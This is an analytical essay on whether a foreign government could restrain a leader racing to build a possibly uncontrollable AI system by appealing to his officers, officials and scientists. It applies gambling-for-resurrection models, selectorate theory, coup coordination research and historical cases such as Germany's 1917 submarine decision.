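# Splitting a Risk-Acceptant Leader from Cautious Elites and Scientists

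## The proposal, and why a leader may accept a risk his supporters would refuse

When a government can neither persuade nor frighten a rival leader, it may try to split him from his supporters by appealing to his generals, ministers or scientists, hoping that they will hold him back.

With advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a ruler might push to build a very powerful system that several of his own experts think may escape human control. He would continue because he expects to lose a race with another state, or his own office, if he stops. A foreign government that fears the accident as much as his experts do could not change his mind. But it might still be able to reach the experts, and the officers and officials who would have to carry out the project.

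A *risk-acceptant leader* prefers a gamble to a certain outcome whose value to his country equals or exceeds the gamble's average value. For example, he would choose a coin toss between victory and ruin over a certain draw. A gamble that is bad for the country can be good for the leader who takes it, and most of the theory below depends on that difference. *Insiders* are the officers, officials and scientists on whom the leader relies and who could advise, obstruct or replace him. *Loss of control* means that humans can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an autonomous system that could "slip from meaningful human control".

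The rival can be any state. The same reasoning is open to an official in Washington who worries about Beijing and an official in Beijing who worries about Washington, and in 2026 the official in Beijing might have had better grounds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a Trump administration set on winning an AI race and a China that "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

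### Deterrence by shared fear

Fear of the technology may restrain a risk-acceptant leader, in which case nobody needs to split him from his supporters. Deterrence by shared fear assumes that whoever decides for each state understands that an uncontrolled AI system would endanger his own state as well as its rival's. It also assumes that he puts his state's survival above everything else, so that the danger restrains him even if nobody threatens him.

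Katzke and Futerman (2024) state the argument most clearly in *The Manhattan Trap*. They assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, as advocates of an American race believe. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but point out that a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would threaten the existence of the state that built it if that state lost control of it. They add that a system would give such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. They also note that theorists expect the risk of losing control to be highest when abilities grow that fast.

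This changes the game between the two states. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system at least as capable as the best humans in every mental field.) Each state's best outcome is to race alone, followed by both holding back, then both racing, and its worst is to hold back alone. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman instead rank mutual restraint highest, and call the resulting game a trust dilemma. A state then has reason to race only if it expects the other to race, and mutual inspections could remove that expectation.

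Hendrycks and colleagues add that rivals have reason to threaten sabotage against a state rushing for AI superiority. If that state loses control of its AI, it endangers every other state, and if it keeps control, it endangers its rivals. The threat of sabotage deters a leader who would rather have no project than a wrecked one. It has much less effect on a leader who expects to lose power without the project, because sabotage would leave him roughly where stopping would have, unless it led to a wider war.

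All of these writers reason from the interests of states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explicitly address the claim that racing serves a nation's self-interest, and conclude that it does not serve even the likely winner. A leader's interests may differ from his country's. The best reason to think so comes from Katzke and Futerman, who warn that a superintelligent system, even if fully under control, would give whoever controls it unprecedented power at home. They consider this a danger to liberal democracy, but an ambitious leader might want that power. His country could therefore be in a trust dilemma while his personal incentives put him in a prisoner's dilemma or simply make him want to race.

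### Warning, bargaining and incitement

A foreign government can try to exploit that gap by *warning* the insiders. It gives them evidence that the project is more dangerous than they think and lets them draw their own conclusions. The evidence can reach them through a published paper, a scientific meeting or a private conversation. They can then use it to argue with the leader or insist on more tests without disobeying anyone.

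*Threatening or rewarding* them works differently, because it changes what happens to them personally. Officers might learn that they will face sanctions or prosecution if the project continues, or that they will keep their rank, money or freedom if they delay it. The foreign government must then convince them that it can and will carry out its threats and promises, and an insider who accepts a reward has started to work for a foreign power.

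The most drastic course is to incite the cautious elites and scientists to disobey orders or remove the leader. This would settle the matter at once if it succeeded, but a failed attempt would give the leader a reason to treat every cautious adviser as a traitor.

People who favour one of these strategies often defend it with arguments that fit another. The case for sharing safety research with a rival's scientists, for example, is easy to make but does not support a broadcast calling on his generals to mutiny. All three strategies depend on the same four conditions: (1) the insiders are more cautious than the leader, (2) they receive the message and believe it, (3) they are able to act on it, and (4) the leader cannot stop them first, for instance by a purge. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. All four would then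 hold about 24% of the time, so a strategy that looks plausible at every step would still fail about three times in four.

The chain starts with a difference in caution between the leader and his generals. The reason for that difference isn't obvious, since they live in the same country and would suffer the same catastrophe.

### Gambling for resurrection

One reason a leader may accept such a risk is that he expects to lose office anyway, so he has little left to lose by taking a long shot. Political scientists call this *gambling for resurrection*.

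Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, traced the behaviour to how citizens discipline leaders. A leader usually knows far more about foreign affairs than the people he answers to. They cannot tell whether an intervention was wise when he ordered it, so they judge him by how it turned out. This rule deters adventurers, but it also removes some competent leaders who made the best available decision and were unlucky. Under the same rule, a leader in a failing war would lose office if he made peace on the present terms, so he fights on even though citizens who knew what he knows would stop.

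Hidden information turns out to be unnecessary. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, derive the gamble from a model in which everyone knows everything. The outcome of a conflict is a number *x* between 0 and 1, with higher numbers better for the leader's country. Each member of the selectorate (everyone with some say in who leads) supports the leader with a probability equal to *x*, and he stays if at least half of them support him. He cares only about office: keeping it counts as 1 and losing it as 0. With *n* members, his chance of staying is approximately

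Φ(√*n* × (*x* − 0.5)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Plotted against *x*, this is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

In an illustrative calculation from the formula, a leader with 200 members and an expected outcome of 0.45, slightly worse than he needs, has a 24% chance of staying. A gamble with even odds of 0.35 or 0.55 has the same average outcome but raises his chance of staying to 39%, so he takes it. The bad result would cut his chance to 2%, and the good one would raise it to 76%. If he starts at 0.55 instead, a gamble of the same size lowers his chance from 76% to 61%, so he declines. Neither gamble makes the country better off on average.

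Goemans and Fey stress that the leader in this model is neutral about risk to his own office. He seeks risk for the country when its prospects are bad and avoids it when they are good, purely because of when his supporters would remove him. The supporters could avoid the gamble by promising to keep him after a defeat, but nobody would believe them, since they would have no reason to keep the promise once the defeat had happened.

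Goemans and Fey's historical case is Germany's decision in January 1917 to wage unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning. By the end of 1916 Germany's leaders thought they would probably lose a long war. They also believed that a peace without spoils would bring down the monarchy, because they had refused political reform and had no other way to reward the working class for its sacrifices. The submarines might force Britain to negotiate within months, but they would very probably bring the United States into the war, and the high command knew it. After a meeting on 8 January, Field Marshal Hindenburg noted, "We count upon war with America". The Emperor's council approved the campaign the next day, and President Wilson asked Congress to declare war on 2 April.

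The case fits the theory well but the strategy badly. The strategy's hope is that sober officers will restrain a reckless politician, but here the generals and admirals wanted the gamble and the Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long resisted it as an all-or-nothing bet that staked Germany's existence. When he asked where the country would stand if the admirals were mistaken, the Admiralty asked where he expected to stand in the autumn, with Germany exhausted and begging for peace. A Reichstag deputy wrote in his diary that Bethmann Hollweg's days as Chancellor were numbered unless he yielded, and he did yield. Goemans and Fey admit that they picked a case in which the gamble was arguably decisive, and that one such case cannot replace a test across many wars.

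In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) had already studied a slightly different question across many wars, which was what happens to leaders after they lose. He compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, and distinguished leaders who stayed in power, leaders who only lost it, and leaders who lost it and were then exiled, imprisoned or killed. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to suffer exile, prison or death whether the defeat was moderate or disastrous. On this account, such a leader is reckless because a moderate defeat would ruin him as much as a disastrous one, so he has no reason to settle for it. Goemans found that wars which mixed regimes were losing lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides.

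A bearable life after office should then make a leader more careful. Krcmaric contrasts two dictators whose enemies were marching on their capitals. Idi Amin of Uganda fled in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until his death. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya fought to the death in 2011, although several states had offered him sanctuary. The two cases suggest that an offer of exile is not enough, and presumably much depends on whether the leader trusts it.

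Both desperate and secure leaders may take risks. In *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025) model a leader who starts an international dispute if his private gain from it exceeds the value of office multiplied by the drop in his chance of keeping it. If a leader is likely to fall, a dispute can raise his chance of staying in office because it makes extreme outcomes more likely, so he would need strong personal objections to stay out. A long-serving autocrat can follow his own preferences because his supporters have grown confident of their rewards and a failure abroad hardly endangers him. Valenzuela Correa and Smith give the example of Saddam Hussein, who invaded Kuwait after ten years in power, lost, and kept his office. They tested the model on disputes involving 178 nations between 1840 and 2014. New leaders of democracies and autocracies entered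 disputes at similarly low rates. With longer tenure, the rate fell slightly for democratic leaders and rose for autocrats.

This second path may do little to explain a gamble on dangerous AI. Saddam could risk failure because his core supporters survived it and crushed the uprisings that followed. Loyal supporters would be little help against an AI system that nobody can stop. A secure autocrat who understood the danger should therefore be careful. If he races anyway, he probably thinks the risk is small, and a warning addressed to him directly might change that belief.

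Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, suggests another reason a leader might gamble. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and will often gamble to escape a sure loss when they would refuse a similar gamble for a gain. A leader who regards first place in AI as his country's rightful position would see second place as a loss, and might run large risks to avoid it.

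Goemans and Fey deliberately leave out this kind of psychology, and who is right matters a lot for the strategy. A leader who gambles because he faces removal has a motive that a general with a safe post does not share. If he gambles because second place feels like a loss, the general may well feel the same way, and so may the scientists who have spent ten years trying to come first.

### How much risk each person would accept

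A small calculation shows who would side with the leader. If victory is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, and the gamble ends in catastrophe with probability *p* and in victory otherwise, its average value is 1 − *p*. A person for whom going without the gamble is worth *v* prefers to gamble as long as 1 − *p* is greater than *v*, or equivalently, as long as *p* is below 1 − *v*. That limit is his *risk threshold*, the highest chance of catastrophe he would accept. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

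Suppose a leader cares only about office and has a 30% chance of keeping it without the gamble. He values declining the gamble at 0.3, so he accepts up to a 70% chance of catastrophe.

By contrast, an officer who is sure of his post under any successor lives nearly as well without victory. He values going without it at 0.9, so he accepts a risk of only 10%.

An officer of the same rank who would fall with the leader keeps a post worth 0.9 if the leader survives and has nothing if the leader falls. Going without the gamble is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to him, so he accepts a risk of up to 73%, slightly more than the leader does.

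Between the two officers lies a whole range, depending on how likely each man thinks he is to keep his post after the leader's fall:

| Person | Chance of keeping his post if the leader falls | Value of going without the gamble | Highest risk of catastrophe he accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | – | 0.30 | 70% |
| Officer who falls with the leader | 0% | 0.27 | 73% |
| Officer with even prospects | 50% | 0.585 | 41.5% |
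| Officer with good prospects | 80% | 0.774 | 22.6% |
| Officer safe under any successor | 100% | 0.90 | 10% |

A split requires insiders who would remain in power after the leader is gone. Knowing the danger is not enough, since the two officers at the ends of the range may hold the same view of the technology. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of losing control is 20%, which most people would call an appalling risk, and the leader goes ahead. An officer in this example opposes him only if he is at least 84% sure of keeping his own post under a new leader. How sure he can be depends largely on how easily the new leader could do without him.

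The calculation makes the harsh assumption that losing office is as bad for a leader as a catastrophe that might kill him, his family and a large part of his country. Some rulers may see it that way, particularly those who expect prison or execution. If the leader could instead expect a retirement worth 0.5, going without the gamble would be worth 0.65 to him, and his threshold would halve to 35%. A believable offer of a safe retirement could thus achieve part of what the strategy expects from the insiders, without asking anybody to turn on him. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the gamble brings victory whenever it avoids catastrophe. If another state may still win the race, so that victory comes only half the time even when control holds, the original leader's threshold drops from 70% to 40%.

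The three ways of approaching insiders change different parts of this sum. A warning raises the estimate of *p* among insiders who believe it. An increase from 5% to 30% turns the safe officer against the project but does not change the position of the officer who would fall with the leader. A warning could change that officer's mind, and the leader's, only by convincing them that catastrophe is much more likely than not.

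Rewards work by changing *v*. A foreign promise that an officer will keep his career, or at least his liberty, after a change of leader moves him down the table towards caution. Threats are harder to target. In this simple version, the gamble ends in victory or catastrophe, and a rival is unlikely to be able to punish anyone after either outcome, so a threat has to take effect while the project is still under way. A threat that falls on insiders whether or not they cooperate is counterproductive, because it lowers the value to them of going without the gamble.

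Urging insiders to act against a leader does not by itself change what they stand to gain or lose. At best, it helps those who already want to stop him act together. But it can change the leader's calculation considerably. If calls for his overthrow persuade him that his chance of keeping office without a triumph is 10% rather than 30%, the highest risk of failure he will accept rises from 70% to 90%.

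Something close to this happened in the winter of 1916. Although Lloyd George, the new British Prime Minister, knew that Germany might turn to unrestricted submarine warfare, he used his first speech in office to name terms that included breaking the power of the "Prussian military caste". Goemans and Fey describe this as little less than asking Germany's rulers to sign their own death warrant. Lloyd George was also telling the German officers, the insiders best placed to prevent the submarine gamble, that they would fall with the regime.

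## What holds a leader's supporters to him: selectorate theory

An officer thinking of abandoning his leader has to consider whether the next one would keep him. That depends largely on how many other people could take his place. If a new leader needs a thousand supporters and can choose them from twenty thousand candidates, an officer with no special tie to him has about a 5% chance of being chosen. That is far too low for someone who wants to be 84% sure of keeping his post before he opposes a gamble with a 20% chance of catastrophe.

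The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith built selectorate theory, a general account of politics, on this problem. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system, democratic or not, by the size of two groups. The *selectorate* (S) is everyone with some say in who leads, which means the electorate in a modern democracy and, in many autocracies, people whose military rank or party membership lets them hope to make and break leaders. The *winning coalition* (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

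A leader keeps his coalition with two kinds of reward. *Private goods*, such as monopolies, kickbacks and access to well-stocked shops, go only to his supporters. Everyone shares *public goods*, such as national security and the rule of law. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to every citizen. If he needs ten supporters, he can give each $100, which they prefer. If he needs a hundred, he can offer only $10 each, and they would rather have the public good.

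A small coalition can tolerate a great deal of damage to the country if the leader compensates its members. If a policy costs every citizen $50 and the leader gives each of his ten supporters $100, they still come out $50 ahead. But no payment can make up for a supporter's own death. This is the main reason to think that a dangerous AI project might divide a coalition that would have tolerated corruption, famine or a lost war.

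### The challenger's offer

In each round of the model, the leader chooses his coalition and announces what he will spend on private and public goods. A challenger then names his own coalition and makes a competing offer, and everyone in the selectorate chooses between the two simultaneously. The leader loses office only if he keeps fewer than W of his own supporters and the challenger gathers at least W.

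The challenger can promise to spend everything he has in his first year, but he can't make a believable promise about later years. Members of the selectorate differ in how attached they are to a given leader, for example through friendship or ideology, and this attachment is called *affinity*. Everybody knows who is attached to the present leader, but attachments to the challenger become known only once he takes office, and he then rebuilds his coalition from the people closest to him. Someone who helped him to power therefore has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in it. The present leader has already picked the people closest to him, so he can promise them a place every year.

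The leader survives by spending just enough, an amount *m\**, to match the challenger's best offer. With its terms rearranged, the condition that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive is

v(*m\**, W) + *a* = (1 − δ) × v(R, W) + δ × [(W/S) × v(*m\**, W) + (1 − W/S) × u(*m\**, W)].

The terms have these meanings:

- R is everything the government can spend in a round. The leader keeps R − *m\** for himself.
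- v(*m\**, W) is what each supporter gets, in public and private goods together, when the leader spends *m\** on a coalition of size W. v(R, W) is the same thing when a challenger spends the whole budget.
- u(*m\**, W) is what people outside the coalition get, which is only the public goods.
- δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight people give to the next round compared with this one. Patient people have a high δ.
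- *a* is the affinity for the leader felt by his least attached supporter, who is the one the challenger tries to win over.

The left side is what staying is worth to this last supporter, and the right side is what leaving is worth. If he stays, he gets v(*m\**, W) in every round. If he leaves, he gets the larger payoff v(R, W) once. After that he gets v(*m\**, W) with probability W/S and only u(*m\**, W) otherwise. The leader pays him just enough to make the two sides equal.

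A simplified case shows how much the ratio matters. Without public goods or affinity, and with every reward measured in money, the condition reduces to *m\** = R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S). If δ is 0.9, a leader whose W/S is 0.05 needs to spend only about 10% of the budget on his supporters. At a W/S of 0.5 he needs to spend 18%, and if every member of the selectorate were sure of a place in the next leader's coalition, he would have to spend all of it.

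This tendency to stay with the incumbent is the *loyalty norm*. It is strongest when W is small and S is large, so leaders do best under rigged elections with universal suffrage, where almost anyone could join the coalition but each person's chance of doing so is tiny. A leader is much less secure in a junta where five of ten colonels can decide who rules, because each colonel has an even chance of keeping his place in the coalition under a new leader.

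Supporters' patience also helps the leader. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in the simplified case, the leader with a W/S of 0.05 has to spend 51% of the budget instead of 10%, because his main advantage lies in future rewards and his supporters now care less about the future. People who think the world may end soon should behave a little like impatient people. Insiders would therefore be more expensive to keep loyal if they believed that a rival's AI might soon kill them all and that no leader of theirs could stop it.

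A leader's illness similarly shortens the time in which his supporters can expect to benefit from him. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, used a new dataset on leaders' health to test how chronic illness and coalition size together affect the likelihood and timing of a leader's removal, and found that illness mattered especially in small-coalition systems. A supporter can expect little from a dying leader or from one whose project may kill everyone, but he will find a medical diagnosis much easier to believe than a forecast about a machine that does not yet exist.

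In the model the leader always survives, because he knows what the challenger can offer and has the money to match it. A split therefore needs something the model leaves out, such as a shock that the leader did not foresee or cannot pay for. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that he can draw on the money he has kept back in such emergencies. They also expect an autocrat's coalition to be shaky at first, since he is still learning whom he can trust and his supporters fear that he will drop them. His supporters feel safer the longer they stay. Valenzuela Correa and Smith rely on the same learning in their account of disputes. This learning makes a split harder to bring about, because the autocrat with the most freedom to take risks also has the most loyal supporters.

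The rules for removal can also affect how many supporters a leader needs. Suppose a council of nine chooses the leader and needs seven votes to replace him. He no longer has to hold a winning coalition, because three loyal members can deny one to any challenger. A foreign government would have to win over seven members to remove him, but only five if a simple majority were enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think such supermajority systems are rare.

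### When a supporter would turn against the project

The theory does not cover projects that might kill the supporters, but a simplified version can. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

A supporter receives a private reward *g* and places a value *k* on staying alive. The leader's project destroys both with probability *p*, and if it goes well the supporter simply keeps what he has. A challenger would stop the project, and would keep this supporter with probability W/S. Staying loyal is worth (1 − *p*)(*g* + *k*) on average, and defecting is worth *k* + *g* × W/S. Defection pays when

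*p* > *g*(1 − W/S)/(*g* + *k*).

If W/S is 0.05 and the supporter gives no weight to survival, he stays until the risk passes 95%. If he values survival at four times his reward, he leaves once the risk passes 19%. With the same value on survival and a W/S of 0.5, as in the junta, he leaves once it passes 10%.

These figures assume that defection always works. If a plot fails half the time and failure costs the plotter everything, the 19% rises to about 60%:

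| W/S | Value of survival | Defects above this risk if the plot is sure to work | Defects above this risk if the plot fails half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Nothing | 95% | 97.5% |
| 0.05 | Four times his reward | 19% | 59.5% |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | Four times his reward | 10% | 55% |

A warning raises *p* and makes *k* count, and the second effect may matter more. Suppose a supporter already thinks the project has a 30% chance of failing, but imagines failure as an expensive embarrassment that would lose him his position. Because he doesn't think his life is at stake, his threshold is 95% and he stays. If he learns that the same failure could kill him, his threshold drops to 19% and he has reason to leave, although his estimate of the odds hasn't changed. Insiders who have heard for years that the project might fail may still not know that failure could kill them.

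W/S and the danger of plotting do not change. When plotting is safe, the thresholds for an entrenched autocracy and a junta differ considerably (19% against 10%). When a failed plot is fatal, they are nearly the same (59.5% against 55%), because the supporter's chance of a job afterwards matters much less than his chance of being shot. This favours mild forms of resistance. If an official who argues against the project and fails loses only his reward, his threshold is about 33%, even if his chance of winning is only 50%.

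The leader can easily respond by paying more. Doubling the supporter's reward raises the threshold from 19% to 32%, and a leader who normally spends a tenth of the budget on his coalition can afford it. The challenger might also continue the project, since he would inherit the same foreign rival and the same fear of coming second. If there is only an even chance that he would stop it, the threshold also rises from 19% to 32%.

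The illustration also makes the strategy look more promising than it is, because in it, one supporter's decision settles the matter. Normally he needs others to act with him. Stopping the project would then be a public good, benefiting both those who took the risk and those who kept quiet, so every cautious insider would prefer that somebody else went first.

Scientists fit the formula badly, in ways that could raise or lower their threshold. Selectorate theory assumes that all members of the selectorate are interchangeable, but a physicist or engineer with rare skills is not. If he is 90% sure that any government would employ him on the same terms, his threshold falls to 2%. If his standing depends entirely on the project that the challenger would cancel, he would lose that standing under the challenger, and his threshold is 20%. He may also have no place in the winning coalition, and then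 his opinion has to reach someone who does to have any effect.

In a large democracy, an ordinary supporter's private reward is tiny. If he values his life at a hundred times what he gets from having his party in office, and W/S is 0.5, he should desert a leader whose project has about a half-percent risk of killing him. Few voters would make this calculation, and they may not get to vote until the project is finished.

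### Autocrats and war

War gives a rough idea of whether small coalitions tolerate risks to the country. If the leader in the earlier example spent all $1,000 on the army, he would win a victory worth $20 to every citizen. Ten supporters would rather lose the war and take $100 each. A hundred supporters would get only $10 each, so they would want him to win. Selectorate theory therefore predicts that leaders with large coalitions avoid wars they may lose and try hard in the wars they fight, while leaders with small coalitions are less selective about the wars they enter.

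Anderson and Souva (2010), in *The Accountability Effects of Political Institutions and Capitalism on Interstate Conflict*, pointed out that earlier tests of such ideas were flawed. A leader who is careful because he must answer to someone should start fewer disputes as his military advantage shrinks, so a test has to look at how his behaviour changes with the balance of power. They found this pattern for coalition size but not for capitalism, which some scholars thought makes leaders accountable by making them depend on the public for revenue.

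That result supports the theory's explanation of why a leader with few supporters can be reckless and stay in power. It provides much less evidence about whether those supporters would leave him if his recklessness endangered them personally. Most wars do not put them in that danger. A defeated autocrat's inner circle can often go on living well, while conscripts and taxpayers bear the losses.

### Disputes over the evidence

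The theory became famous for the breadth of its claims. In the 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*, the theory's four founders reported that coalition size helps explain economic growth, public health, education, civil liberties and much else, even after accounting for how democratic a country is.

*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) showed that the book had not really controlled for democracy. Countries with large coalitions tend to be democratic, so it is hard to tell which of the two features produces a good outcome. The book used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, then controlled only for the part of the score that they did not predict. This credited W with everything it had in common with democracy. Clarke and Stone proved that the method gives exactly the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out.

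When Clarke and Stone put the real democracy score back, 33 of 70 published results either lost statistical significance or reversed. In the corrected analysis, larger coalitions were linked to lower government spending, not higher as the book had reported. They also found that the book's estimate of the life expectancy gain from the largest coalitions compared with the smallest, nearly 13.5 years, was more than four times too large.

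Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of the method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests without the faulty step and controlled for the aspects of democracy that coalition size does not capture. Coalition size had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of them, it also explained more of the variation than the other aspects of democracy did.

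For splitting a leader from his supporters, both sides were arguing about the wrong outcomes. Vaccination rates and road building can show whom a government serves, but not whether an insider stays loyal because he fears that a new leader would drop him. The data are also too coarse to isolate that fear. Clarke and Stone note that the measure of coalition size (W) takes only five values, that the measure of selectorate size (S) takes only three, and that W and W/S correlate at 0.99. The loyalty argument depends on W/S, and researchers can't separate its effect from that of W in these data. When Clarke and Stone tried what they considered a more suitable measure of W/S, ten results contradicted the theory, seventeen were insignificant and two supported it. Ryan Kennedy published a more general critique of the theory's indicators in 2009.

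Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, challenged the theory's mathematics instead. They built simple models from its core assumptions and left out some modelling choices that they considered peculiar. Their models did not clearly support two of the theory's well-known predictions, that democracies avoid fighting each other and that leaders with broad support rely on public goods. Such leaders might turn to *club goods*, which a group shares and outsiders cannot use. Arena and Nicoletti still think that coalition size matters, and their revision suggests another way for a leader to keep insiders on his side. A ruling party might regard victory in an AI race as a club good, because only its members would share the power. Members who expected that would have more to gain from the project than the supporter in the illustration.

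### Does the theory fit autocracies?

Specialists doubt the theory most in autocracies, where the loyalty norm should be strongest. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, compared communist and capitalist governments in East Asia. China, Vietnam and North Korea have the same scores for W and S in nearly every year with data, yet China and Vietnam began to grow rapidly after decades of failure, while North Korea stayed poor. Gallagher and Hanson argue that the theory cannot account for this difference because it assumes every member of the selectorate has the same preferences, so only the size of a coalition can matter, not who is in it.

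This objection bears directly on the strategy. Two leaders may each depend on a thousand people, but if one thousand are cautious engineers and the other thousand are men who made their careers by promising to overtake the Americans, the same warning will affect the two groups very differently. W/S does not capture this difference.

Gallagher and Hanson also complain that the original theory gives people outside the selectorate almost no influence. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had already amended it to include the threat of revolution. But in that version a leader chooses only the total amount of public goods, so he cannot offer schools and growth while withholding political freedom, as Chinese leaders have done. When state firms laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001, many strikers received the wages and pensions they were owed, and their organisers went to prison. An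 autocrat who fears unrest may therefore care what the public thinks of a dangerous project, even though the public cannot vote him out.

W and S may also not exist in any usable sense where no real rules govern the succession. Gallagher and Hanson (2015) make this argument in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* and call the theory a "blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. In such a country, neither an insider nor a foreign intelligence service can calculate the insider's chance of keeping his post under a new leader. The insider has to guess from what happened to other people, which may make him more cautious about defecting than a calculated ratio would.

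Their account of China's reforms also shows that a ruling coalition's views can change while its size stays much the same. In the early 1980s Deng Xiaoping sent dozens of party officials to Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore to see how far China had fallen behind. He and his allies then brought provincial leaders who benefited from reform into the Central Committee and rewarded local officials for growth and foreign investment. The officials who travelled saw the kind of unwelcome evidence a foreign government might hope to supply, but their own leader had sent them to see it.

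## When insiders can stop or remove a leader

An insider who thinks a project is too dangerous can advise the leader against it, vote against it if a committee has to approve it, delay it or refuse to carry it out, or help to remove the leader. These four options are listed roughly from least to most dangerous for him.

### Advice, votes and delay

Insiders need only access to the leader to advise him, but he decides who gets it. In *The Politics of Dictatorship*, Frantz and Ezrow (2011) argue that a dictator who can pick his own advisers chooses men who are unlikely to overthrow him, and that these men also tend to be less competent. Because they depend on him entirely, they withhold what he does not want to hear. Advisers who rose through a party or an army have some standing of their own and can be blunter.

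A leader may go ahead despite a blunt warning from an adviser. In the spring of 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who also overruled scientists' objections to nuclear tests, proposed secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His senior colleague Anastas Mikoyan later recalled warning him that the Americans would find the missiles and would not tolerate them. Khrushchev sent Marshal Biryuzov, the commander of the missile forces, to inspect the island, and he reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. American aircraft photographed the missiles that October.

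A vote or veto requires a forum with authority and enough members willing to use it. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that dictators accept ruling councils and politburos because these make their rule more stable. Regular meetings let members see what the ruler is doing and let him show that he is keeping to their power-sharing agreement. But the council restrains him only as long as its members can credibly threaten to turn against him.

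The Soviet Union had such a forum in 1962, the party Presidium (as the Politburo was then called). It approved the Cuban deployment unanimously, with Mikoyan voting in favor. A member who expects to lose has little reason to vote against the leader, since he would mark himself as an opponent without stopping the project.

Insiders can delay or refuse an order only if they control how it is carried out. James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary in 1974, said years later that he had told commanders in President Nixon's last days in office to check any nuclear order from the White House with him or the secretary of state. Nixon gave no nuclear order, so nobody knows whether the commanders would have waited.

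Quiet delay is much safer for insiders than open refusal because a leader can't easily tell caution from ordinary slowness. The scientists on an AI project could ask for another month of tests, and few politicians could say whether they needed it. Delay works best when nobody else can do the job. If a second laboratory is competing for the same work, the leader can give the project to the one whose scientists are less worried.

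### Why removal is a coordination problem

Insiders bring down more dictators than popular uprisings do. In the data Svolik uses in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, about two-thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those. However, of the 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 that Singh collected in *Seizing Power*, about half failed.

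Singh also drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He explains the outcome of coups as a *coordination game*, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. An officer who joins a coup alone will probably be ruined, but if most of the army joins, he is safe and the officers who stayed loyal are in danger.

An illustrative calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose any six of ten insiders can remove the leader. An insider who joins a failed plot loses four times what he would gain from a successful one, and one who stays out neither gains nor loses. Joining is then worthwhile only if the plot has more than an 80% chance of success. An insider who joins needs at least five of the other nine to join too. If he assumes they are equally likely to join and decide independently, he must think each of them is more than about 64% likely to join. If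 he puts that likelihood at 50%, the plot has a 50% chance of success. At 60% the plot's chance is 73%, and at 70% it is 90%.

This calculation leaves out the danger of the leader's project. All ten insiders might privately think the project insane, and still none would act against him. Warning each man separately may change his opinion of the project without changing what he expects the other nine to do. A public warning would let him know that the others had heard it, but the leader would hear it too.

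Expectations can also shift quickly in a plot's favour. If the plotters would ruin anyone who stood aside, and that loss would be three times what a successful plotter gains, an insider in the example should join as soon as the chance of success passes 50%. Singh calls the plotters' attempt to create such a belief "making a fact". According to a review of the book in Australian Outlook, they bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined them. High rank helps a great deal, since a general who claims to have the army behind him is easier to believe than a captain.

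The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed at this point. The plotters confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in the Crimea, and the Soviet specialist Arnold Horelick said in the Los Angeles Times article *Gorbachev and Khrushchev* that the coup would have been much harder with him in Moscow. But they left Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, free to denounce them from the top of a tank. Officers could see that the outcome was undecided, the KGB's commandos did not storm Yeltsin's headquarters, and the coup collapsed within three days.

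Insiders may also lose the ability to act if they wait. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a dictator who keeps trying to take power from his ruling coalition, which threatens a coup to deter him. The threat still works in a "contested" dictatorship, but in an "established" one the dictator has gathered so much power that it no longer does. The best time to restrain an autocrat is therefore early in his rule, although Valenzuela Correa and Smith found that autocrats enter more disputes as their tenure lengthens.

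How easily insiders can remove a leader also depends on the kind of regime. Frantz and Ezrow expect it to be easiest in military regimes, where insiders already have a chain of command and troops. A ruling party gives its members an organisation but no troops. In a *personalist regime*, one man controls appointments and policy, and no party or military body can check him. Insiders there have neither organisation nor troops, and they compete with each other for his favour.

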